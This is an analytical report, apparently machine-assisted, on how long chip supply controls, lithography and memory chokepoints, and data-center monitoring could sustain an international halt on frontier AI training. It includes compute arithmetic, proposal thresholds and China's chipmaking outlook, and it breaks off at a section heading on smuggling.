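# How long chip supply controls and data-center monitoring could sustain a halt on AI training

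## What a training halt must prevent, and what decides how long it lasts

A training halt is an enforced ban on training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated level of computing power or capability. To train a model, computers process a very large body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. A halt would stop this for the largest new models but would usually let existing models keep running, which is called inference. No group of governments has ever tried a halt, so any estimate of how long one could last rests on indirect evidence, such as the record of chip smuggling or the size of the smallest data center that analysts can spot from orbit.

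Published estimates of how long a halt could last differ widely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that any tolerable inspection regime would last only a few years if training methods kept improving at their past rate. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint, October 2026), three Berkeley professors think a pause could hold for a decade or more. The two estimates assume different halts. The first assumes that research continues freely and that chips capable of training models stay in use. The Berkeley professors would have factories switch to chips that can run approved models but cannot practically train new ones, and would then phase out the older chips.

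### Why enforcement would run through hardware

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* lists three sources of progress in AI: better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms. Outsiders can count chips, but an algorithm is an idea that someone can email across a border.

Chips are also hard to do without because frontier training runs are so large. The standard measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest public estimate for any run as of September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to finish the run. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of chips or more, each with fast memory beside the processor, and run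 them together for months.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, explains why frontier training's dependence on computing power helps an enforcer. The data centers that supply this power are physically large. Owners can lock chips away, unlike published methods, and inspectors can measure how much computing a set of chips can do. Supply is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

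Some proposals rely more on inspectors than on hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies with access to staff messages and work logs. This could start sooner than schemes that depend on new security hardware. But inspectors in known laboratories would learn little about secret projects, which would still need chips.

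### Where things stood in early December 2026

There were voluntary delays and some calls for more, but no binding international halt. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused parts of their training in the summer of 2026 after security incidents with their own models. Both companies traced the incidents partly to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error (Fortune, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Smaller research runs continued in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed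 human ability.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement did not ask for a pause.

Governments had not gone as far. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its four commitments cover internal controls, auditors and board oversight, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes them as voluntary and close to what the companies had already promised. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories set dates for the commitments at a meeting on 3 December, with minimum standards due by the end of January 2027. Twenty-two national and European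 leaders had called in September for a UN-backed body that could set standards and enable verification, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed.

The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents. Around the same time, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he and President Xi reportedly settled on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Some of the supply controls that a halt would depend on are therefore already in place, but they are being used to compete, and there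 is no halt.

### From a stock of chips to a training run

Whether a given pile of chips threatens a halt depends on how much training it can do in a given time. The conversion is a multiplication:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% is a reasonable estimate for a well-run site. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Scher and colleagues define one H100e as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or roughly 10^15.

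Take 10,000 H100e, which is also about the smallest site that analysts can reliably pick out in satellite images. In one year, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, they deliver

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP.

That stock passes 10^25 FLOP in about a month and reaches 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about four years. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| Stock (H100e) | FLOP per year | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 5 × 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
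|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1.26 × 10^26 | 3 days | 1 month | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 1 month | 2 months |

The 5 × 10^26 column is out of date. Developers have not published how much compute they used to train the closed models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used in frontier training had doubled about every six months over the previous decade. If that trend continued after September 2025, the largest runs of December 2026 would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 10,000 H100e would need more than twenty years to match one. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but it fits the judgement of the Berkeley professors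 in Mint that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

The formula also slightly overstates what a violator could do, because it assumes that every chip runs all year without failing and that all the chips are on one fast network.

### Where proposals draw the line

A halt needs a training threshold, the amount of compute above which it forbids a run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight published proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds: those of Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last column here applies the conversion above.

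| Proposal (all 2025) | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed | Time for 10,000 H100e to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100e | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 | 8 years |
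| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 | 8 years |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and the largest training runs developers had already done fall between them. A ceiling of 10^27 operations would allow a run twice the size of the largest publicly estimated as of September 2025. Much of the restriction in Miotti's scheme comes from its speed limit of 10^19 operations per second, the peak output of 10,000 H100e. A cluster of that size would take eight years to reach the ceiling on total compute. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a cluster at that limit would reach the ceiling in under ten months.

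Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of that September 2025 estimate. Training new models of the size companies now sell would be illegal, though existing ones could stay in service. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list.

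A hidden stock of 10,000 H100e could break the 10^24 FLOP rule over a long weekend, but a model trained with that much compute is small by current standards. The violator would still need years of computing to reach the frontier. The low limit therefore leaves a margin between breaking the rule and building something dangerous, though better algorithms then shrink that margin.

The 16-chip limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted follows from the same reasoning. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. A cluster just below the limit would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To stop people from wiring many small groups together, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, work on one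 task, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines.

None of these numbers measures capability directly. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can perform like a frontier model if its operator uses far more compute to run it, for instance by having it attempt a problem many times. A threshold on training compute does not limit this.

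### Three tasks for the enforcers

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that hardware must be under control wherever there is enough of it to break the agreement. Enforcers therefore have to bring every new chip under monitoring, find the chips that already exist, and keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work. If they fail at any one of these tasks, the halt fails.

The supply of new chips is the easiest part to control because a few companies dominate each critical step of production. Enforcers could track each chip from the factory through packaging to an approved data center and refuse all other transfers. If tracking failed, they could close the factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats closure as a separate plan, a moratorium on chip production, and argues that rival states could easily verify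 it because satellite images and electricity use would reveal whether a factory was idle.

Chips already sold are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues write that even if new production reduces these chips to a small share of the total, there will still be enough of them to train a dangerous system. Voluntary declarations would not resolve this between rivals, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding these chips to be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to check. They add that if new chips never escape control, the search has to succeed only once, at the start.

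As a last resort, enforcers can use today's technology to cut the power to chips at a declared site, one that its owner has reported and opened to monitoring. Less drastic measures aim to keep useful work going. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring companies to use all their compute to serve existing models. Inspectors would then have to tell serving from training, which they could do with physical access, cameras and power meters, or by rerunning a sample of the declared work. Security features inside the chips would make inspections less intrusive, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board found no agreement on whether such features could ever satisfy rival states. Expert views ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

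Koopmanschap and Barten test only technical feasibility. They leave out how the United States and China would check each other's policing, and what anyone would do after catching a violator. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, which matter more as training requires less computing power.

### Cheating parties and holdouts

A halt faces different threats from parties, which have joined it and accept its inspections, and holdouts, which have not joined. A measure that works well against one group may do nothing about the other.

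A party could violate the halt secretly or openly. A secret project can use only hidden compute, the chips that enforcers have not located or do not monitor. It also risks discovery, which could bring down the whole agreement, because inspectors are in the party's declared data centers and can ask to see suspicious buildings, and its researchers may talk. A party that violates the halt openly can expel the inspectors and use its declared chips for training. The key measure is then breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from what is permitted to what is forbidden. A country with 500,000 H100e in declared sites could match the September 2025 record in a month. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in existence keeps breakout time short, and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition dismantled both the chips and the supply chain.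 *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China, finds that if permitted compute keeps growing while both sides comply, a secret program catches up with the frozen frontier sooner.

A holdout country has no inspectors on its soil, so it can build a vast data center openly. Finding the site helps only if other countries are willing to act on what they see. The coalition can use supply controls against the holdout, backed by sanctions and, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, by escalating steps to disrupt the project. The holdout is then limited to the chips it already owns and those it can make, smuggle in or rent abroad.

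How long a halt can last depends heavily on who stays out of it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimated that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Mathur reports that Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months in November 2026. These figures are times to reach the present frontier. Going past it would take longer, and supply controls could lengthen both periods.

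### The four quantities that set duration

The amount of compute a violator has hidden when the halt begins sets its baseline training speed. With twice as many hidden chips, it would reach any given total of training compute in half the time, so an error in the initial chip count directly affects how many years the halt can last.

Leaked new chips add to that stock each year, so the effect of leakage grows over time. If a cheating party hides 10,000 H100e at the outset and obtains another 10,000 each year, arriving evenly, it reaches 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years instead of the four that the original stock alone would take. For a holdout, leakage includes any chips its own factories produce.

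Another factor is the yearly chance of detection, which compounds. A project with a 50% chance of being discovered each year has about a 6% chance of staying hidden for four years. If the yearly chance of discovery is 20%, it has a 41% chance of staying hidden that long. The detection rate matters mainly for parties that cheat, and it helps only if discovery leads to a response.

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, weakens every other control. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year. At that rate, the cheat with 10,000 H100e would finish sooner by waiting for better methods before it trains. If it leaves its chips idle for sixteen months and then trains for eleven, it reaches the capability of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 27 months instead of four years. With a 50% risk of detection each year, its chance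 of finishing undetected rises from 6% to 21%. This assumes that methods keep improving during a halt, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware.

The four also reinforce one another. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that untracked hardware makes both algorithmic progress and distributed training (one model trained across many separate sites) more dangerous, because developers could apply them to more unmonitored chips. It also judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold and scattered. If so, a halt would be easiest to enforce on the supply of new chips.

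## Industry data on lithography, memory and fabrication: how long new chips can be held back

To make an AI chip, a factory uses lithography machines to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer and builds processors from those patterns. Other factories make stacks of fast memory, and a packaging plant joins the memory to the processor. A few companies dominate these steps, so governments could hold back most new chips by controlling a small number of sites. The main exception is China, which has its own slower and more wasteful version of much of this supply chain. Analysts disagree by up to a decade about when it will catch up.

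### From wafer to finished chip

The finest circuit patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, only the Dutch company ASML has mastered EUV lithography at scale. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The Netherlands controls exports of the machines. Germany and the United States also have some control over production, because ASML developed its light source with the German laser maker TRUMPF and with Cymer, an American company that ASML later bought.

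Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with wavelengths of 193 nm or more. The best of them, immersion machines, focus the light further through a layer of very pure water. ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion machines too, and Nikon of Japan is its only established rival. If ASML stopped shipping machines, factories would keep running the ones they have, so chip output would stop growing but would hardly fall until those machines began to wear out.

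Logic fabrication, the manufacture of processors, depends on TSMC in Taiwan. The industry labels each manufacturing generation by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser, more efficient circuits. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. If its factories stopped, the supply of new processors would end once the wafers already in production were finished.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Three companies sell nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of world HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to figures in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). SK Hynix and Samsung, which together have more than four-fifths of the market, are South Korean, and Micron is American. Without new HBM, chipmakers could finish AI chips only until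 their stocks of memory ran out.

The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the HBM. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale or yield. Stopping this step would end the output of finished chips almost immediately. Chips are also convenient to count here, since every one must be packaged before use.

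Closing the packaging plants would cut the supply of new chips within days, and closing the memory and processor factories would do so within weeks or months. An embargo on lithography machines takes years, and most current policy towards China relies on it.

### Denying equipment to one country, or accounting for every chip

Today's controls use the concentrated supply chain to deny equipment to China while other countries keep producing. Chinese companies have responded by buying machines before bans took effect, pushing older machines harder, paying smugglers and developing their own equipment.

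Denying sales to China also costs the suppliers money. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. These companies use Chinese sales to help pay for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors.

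A joint halt would use the same concentration of chip production to account for all output, including China's. As each chip left the factory, it would be entered in a registry that tracks who holds it and where. Closing factories would remain the fallback, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible because there are so few advanced factories, packaging plants and HBM producers.

Accounting for everything is stronger than denial for a simple reason. A denial policy fails once the target learns to make the equipment, whereas a joint scheme could cover the new factories as well, provided that inspectors could enter them. It would also shrink the open market from which smugglers now draw. The price is that all six of the main producing countries would have to cooperate:

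- Taiwan would have to admit inspectors to TSMC's factories and packaging plants, where most of the counting would take place.
- South Korea would have to report every HBM stack from SK Hynix and Samsung, and the United States would have to do the same for Micron.
- The Netherlands and Japan would have to report each lithography machine they ship and use service visits to confirm where it is. Japan and the United States would also have to track other essential equipment.
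- China would have to open its processor and memory factories to foreign inspectors and disclose where its chip designers get their HBM.

China's participation is the hardest to secure, because current controls are meant to hold back its chip factories and Beijing would have to show its adversaries exactly how advanced they are. American factories would have to accept inspection too. A registry would be easier to agree to than a complete stop, because companies could keep selling approved chips.

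If China joined, any remaining holdout would be in a weak position because it would have to build up nearly all four steps from a much lower base than China's. If China stayed out, the coalition would again have to rely on denying it supplies, and the length of the halt would depend on China's progress.

### The controls on lithography and memory in late 2026

No EUV machine has gone to China. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out since.

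The controls on DUV machines are looser. In 2023 the Dutch government extended its restrictions to the best immersion machines, but Low and colleagues note that Chinese factories can still get one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di. Chinese companies bought heavily while they could, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that puts 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese factories, up from less than half that many when 2023 ended. Low and colleagues cite about 180 imported between 2021 and 2024. The two counts cover different periods and perhaps different types of machine, but either would be enough machines to keep producing chips for years.

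The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, would close most of the remaining routes. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate version. The US government would first negotiate with its allies for matching restrictions. It would have 150 days after enactment, extendable by up to 90, to decide whether the talks had succeeded. If they had failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on foreign suppliers itself. Repairs, software updates and other services at named Chinese sites would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

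The bill had not passed by early December 2026. Its sponsors expect Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and Congress is due to decide within weeks. The Dutch government has called the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and the Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing in November that he was working to stop it. The Dutch want to decide case by case. A ban on new DUV machines would also tighten the supply of 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply.

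This dispute suggests that a halt could meet resistance even from American allies. The Netherlands already restricts exports of EUV machines, yet it opposes a wider ban that the United States would impose on it. A negotiated halt might get more cooperation because it would also bind the United States, but ASML would still lose sales.

The main control on HBM dates from December 2024, when the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting certain advanced types to China. The controls have raised the price of HBM in China but have not cut off the supply. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that Chinese companies increasingly rely on grey-market HBM, at several times the price paid elsewhere. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, raised the quoted price of its best processor card by 20% to 50% within two months in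 2026, to more than 250,000 yuan. HBM was scarce worldwide at the time, so the controls explain only part of that increase.

### Chinese AI chips made without EUV

SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, makes AI processors on imported DUV machines. A single DUV exposure cannot print features as fine as these processors need, so SMIC builds up each pattern from several exposures (multipatterning). The exposures have to line up with each other, and misalignments cause defects (TrendForce, 2025). Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times think that about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%. TrendForce relayed reports that SMIC's newer 5 nm process has yields as low as 33% and that its wafers cost up to 50% more than TSMC's.

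If the usual yield is 80%, those last figures make a working 5 nm chip from SMIC about 3.6 times as expensive as one from TSMC. That would ruin a commercial manufacturer without state support, but it would not stop a government that had decided to build a forbidden model. Low yields are therefore better evidence about how many chips China can make than about whether it can make them at all.

Observers disagree about how much further DUV machines can shrink chip features. Low and colleagues treat 7 nm as the practical limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese manufacturers are "not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. But HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* points out that SMIC has made chips denser than those of Intel's 18A process by one measure, the spacing between transistor gates, though at much greater cost.

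Huawei is even more optimistic and expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, partly by folding circuits to shorten signal paths, according to a Russian-language report, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The company also plans to release a new AI chip each year to 2029, with each generation roughly doubling the computing power of the last. If density does not improve, much of that gain would have to come from using more silicon per chip. A factory with a fixed number of wafers would then make fewer, larger chips, and the total computing power it produces would rise much less than Huawei's plan suggests.

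SMIC's advanced capacity is already short. Huawei took 43% of it for 2026 and its rival Cambricon 11%, and 15 Chinese designers of AI chips compete for space on the same production line, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. Even so, chip volumes are large. Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller designers, is sending 100,000 processors to ByteDance this year. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its "super-nodes", clusters built from the older Ascend 910C chip, as reported in City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950DT, at a single data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

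The DeepSeek order gives a sense of what a Chinese holdout could do with domestic chips alone. The Ascend 950 series performs 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*. AI chips usually run at half that speed in the 16-bit arithmetic used to define an H100e, so one Ascend 950DT is worth about half an H100e and the whole order about 80,000. At 40% utilisation:

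80,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^27 FLOP per year.

That one site could match the largest publicly estimated training run of September 2025 in six months. It would need about three years to reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a rough extrapolation of the size of a frontier run in December 2026. In practice it might be slower, because DeepSeek intends to use the site for running models and Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia chips. Controls on machines and memory limit how fast China's domestic chip stock grows, but they have clearly not kept it from becoming large.

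### Memory is the tightest constraint

Chinese chip designers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise their output, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Their best hope for a domestic supply is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory chips. In late October, CXMT expected to start limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. According to Popa's account of the Reuters report, CXMT's yield is 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. These figures come from anonymous sources, and nobody has confirmed them independently.

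At such yields, CXMT must start two to four times as many units as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. It can partly compensate with volume, and OhmyNews reports that the company plans to switch 20% of its memory capacity to HBM during 2026. Yields also tend to rise once a factory is in regular production, so this gap could close faster than the one in lithography.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT carries 144 gigabytes of what the company calls proprietary HBM, but Huawei has not said who makes the memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found no Chinese manufacturer producing HBM in volume by late November. Huawei may be using stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory chips, or it may have a domestic supplier that outsiders have not identified.

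If the memory in Huawei's best chips is foreign, strict accounting at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would stop production of those chips once Huawei's memory stocks ran out. If the memory is Chinese, that control is already weakening. Software can also reduce the need for HBM. For example, storing a model's parameters in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halves the memory traffic, although this helps more with running a model than with training one.

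### When China might build its own lithography machines

China is furthest behind in lithography. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes a supply-chain executive who called local lithography tools "still a blank spot". The rest of China's equipment industry is doing better. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

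China makes its own immersion DUV machines, and a state-backed company in Shanghai has brought together several of the teams working on them. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. At five a year, China would need 68 years to replace the 340 DUV machines it already has.

Analysts expect production to speed up but disagree on how soon. The bank UBS thinks China could reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicts fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. Low and colleagues center their forecast on the mid-2030s.

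They disagree partly because UBS forecasts the production of machines, while Low and colleagues ask when chip factories will use Chinese machines for large-scale commercial production at 7 nm, which requires years of joint work between toolmaker and factory. The later date seems the better guide to when China could expand chip production without ASML's machines. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago and that he has yet to hear of its use in mass production.

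A team that includes former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The machine generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip. The government aims to produce chips with it in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026, Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date.

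Forecasts for commercial production are much later. UBS thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade, and the Korean specialists quoted in The Tribune have similar doubts. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Low and colleagues suggest the late 2030s as a starting point, based on ASML's history. ASML had arguably pre-commercial machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. Adding the same 13 years to the date of the Shenzhen prototype gives 2038.

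China's EUV light sources suggest a similar range. A startup called Langdao Silex showed one in October 2026 with an output of just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares it to the roughly 10-watt sources that ASML used in 2007 and the 11-watt sources that Cymer supplied in 2012. If China took as long from there as ASML did to reach commercial use, it would get there between 2033 and 2038. The comparison probably overstates Langdao's progress, because the company seems to measure its light at the source, before the losses on the way to the wafer. Langdao promises a commercial product in three to five years, but that would be a light source and not a complete machine.

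A single precedent is weak evidence, and China may go faster than ASML did, since it knows that the technique works and has hired people who built it. The late dates also refer to commercial-scale production. A government that wanted tens of thousands of chips for one forbidden project could accept a slow, unreliable machine that no company would buy. For such a project, the 2028 and 2030 dates matter more, even if they slip by several years.

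### How long installed machines run without servicing

Lithography machines need regular repairs, replacement parts and software updates, and chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to limit interruptions. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. IO+ gives no source for the estimate, and no country has yet lost service on this scale, so the number is best treated as a rough guide.

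Advanced chips would probably suffer first, because multipatterning leaves little room for misalignment. Lower yields would reduce production without stopping it. If the share of working chips dropped from 40% to 20%, SMIC would still produce half as many as before.

A holdout could stretch the period further by stripping some machines to repair others. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and these could be used for parts. A lithography veteran writing in Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein argues that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. A service ban would then reduce output in the short term but speed up the replacement of ASML in the long term.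 ASML's finance chief also argues that the MATCH Act would accelerate Chinese development, though he has an interest in saying so because he estimates that a full service ban would cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%.

The MATCH Act would provide the first real test. If it became law in late December 2026, the period for persuading allies would end between late May and late August 2027. If ASML then withdrew and the estimate of 12 to 18 months were right, Chinese yields would be falling by mid-2028 to early 2029. China would have about two years from now to prepare.

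The same delay would apply if China joined a halt and later broke it. Its factories could keep making chips for at least a year after ASML's engineers left.

### Hiding a chip factory

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex. They expect this barrier to hold for the next few years and then weaken, because less demanding chips will be enough as the training threshold falls. Even then, they argue, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

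The claim is convincing for a factory that uses EUV machines. ASML is the only supplier, and its engineers have to visit the machines to keep them running. Someone building a secret factory would have to steal a machine or develop one. The Shenzhen project shows that a state can hide part of such an effort, because the public learned of the prototype only in December 2025, months after it was finished. But the prototype has made no chips, the wider programme employs thousands of engineers, and foreign intelligence services may have known of it earlier.

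The claim is weaker for a factory that uses DUV machines, because a dangerous number of chips takes very little silicon. A violator who wanted 10,000 H100e would need 20,000 chips like the Ascend 950DT. A standard wafer has room for about 60 large processor dies, of which about 24 would work at a yield of 40%. With one or two dies in each chip, the violator would need roughly 800 to 1,700 wafers. Over a year, that is 70 to 140 wafers a month, while a commercial factory typically processes tens of thousands a month.

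A secret factory would be hard to build even at this small volume. It would need nearly the full set of machines, ultra-pure chemicals, a clean room and people who have run the process before. It would also need HBM and packaging, which would have to be secret too. Because the difficulty lies in assembling the equipment and staff, enforcers would have to track DUV machines as carefully as EUV machines. A few of the several hundred DUV machines could go missing more easily than any of the much scarcer EUV machines.

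Cheating inside a known factory looks easier than building a secret one. Outsiders do not know SMIC's true yield, and published figures for its advanced processes range from 33% to about 40%. If a factory achieved a 40% yield but reported 35%, it could divert one working chip in eight. On a run of 160,000 working chips, that would be 20,000, or about 10,000 H100e. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the tests that separate working chips from defective ones and having the rejects destroyed, but not by only counting wafers at the gate.

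### Years before a holdout could replace each step

The estimates below are for China, which is much further along in chipmaking than any other possible holdout. They count from December 2026 and assume present controls continue.

| Step | Estimated time until China could replace it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2 to 4 years to the first working chips on official and insider dates; 8 to 13 years or more to commercial production | Moderate. Most forecasts for commercial production roughly agree, but Low and colleagues have only ASML as a precedent, and the earlier dates come from anonymous sources |
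| Immersion DUV machines | 2 to 10 years | Weak. Forecasts differ widely, and current output is about five machines a year |
| Processors at about 7 nm | Already replaced, using imported machines; yields might degrade 12 to 18 months after servicing ended | Strong that production exists; weak on how long it would last without ASML |
| Processors at TSMC's current 2 nm | Probably no sooner than commercial EUV machines | Moderate. Huawei claims that it can reach similar densities by other means, but has not shown it |
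| HBM | Less than 1 year to small quantities of lower performance; no dated forecast for volume production | Moderate on CXMT, from anonymous sources; weak on Huawei, whose supplier is unknown |
| Advanced packaging | Some capacity exists, since Huawei sells chips with HBM; no dated forecast for matching TSMC | Weak. Little public data on Chinese capacity or yields |

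## Enforcement records on finished chips: smuggling and rented computing power

A country that cannot make enough AI chips can try to buy them, smuggle them in or rent time on them abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its most powerful AI chips from China. Nobody had tried to deny AI chips to a determined buyer on this scale before, so the results are the best available evidence of how much computing power would get past a halt's supply controls. They apply most directly to a country that refuses to join the halt, because China never accepted the US controls and does not help enforce them.

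### How the rules changed

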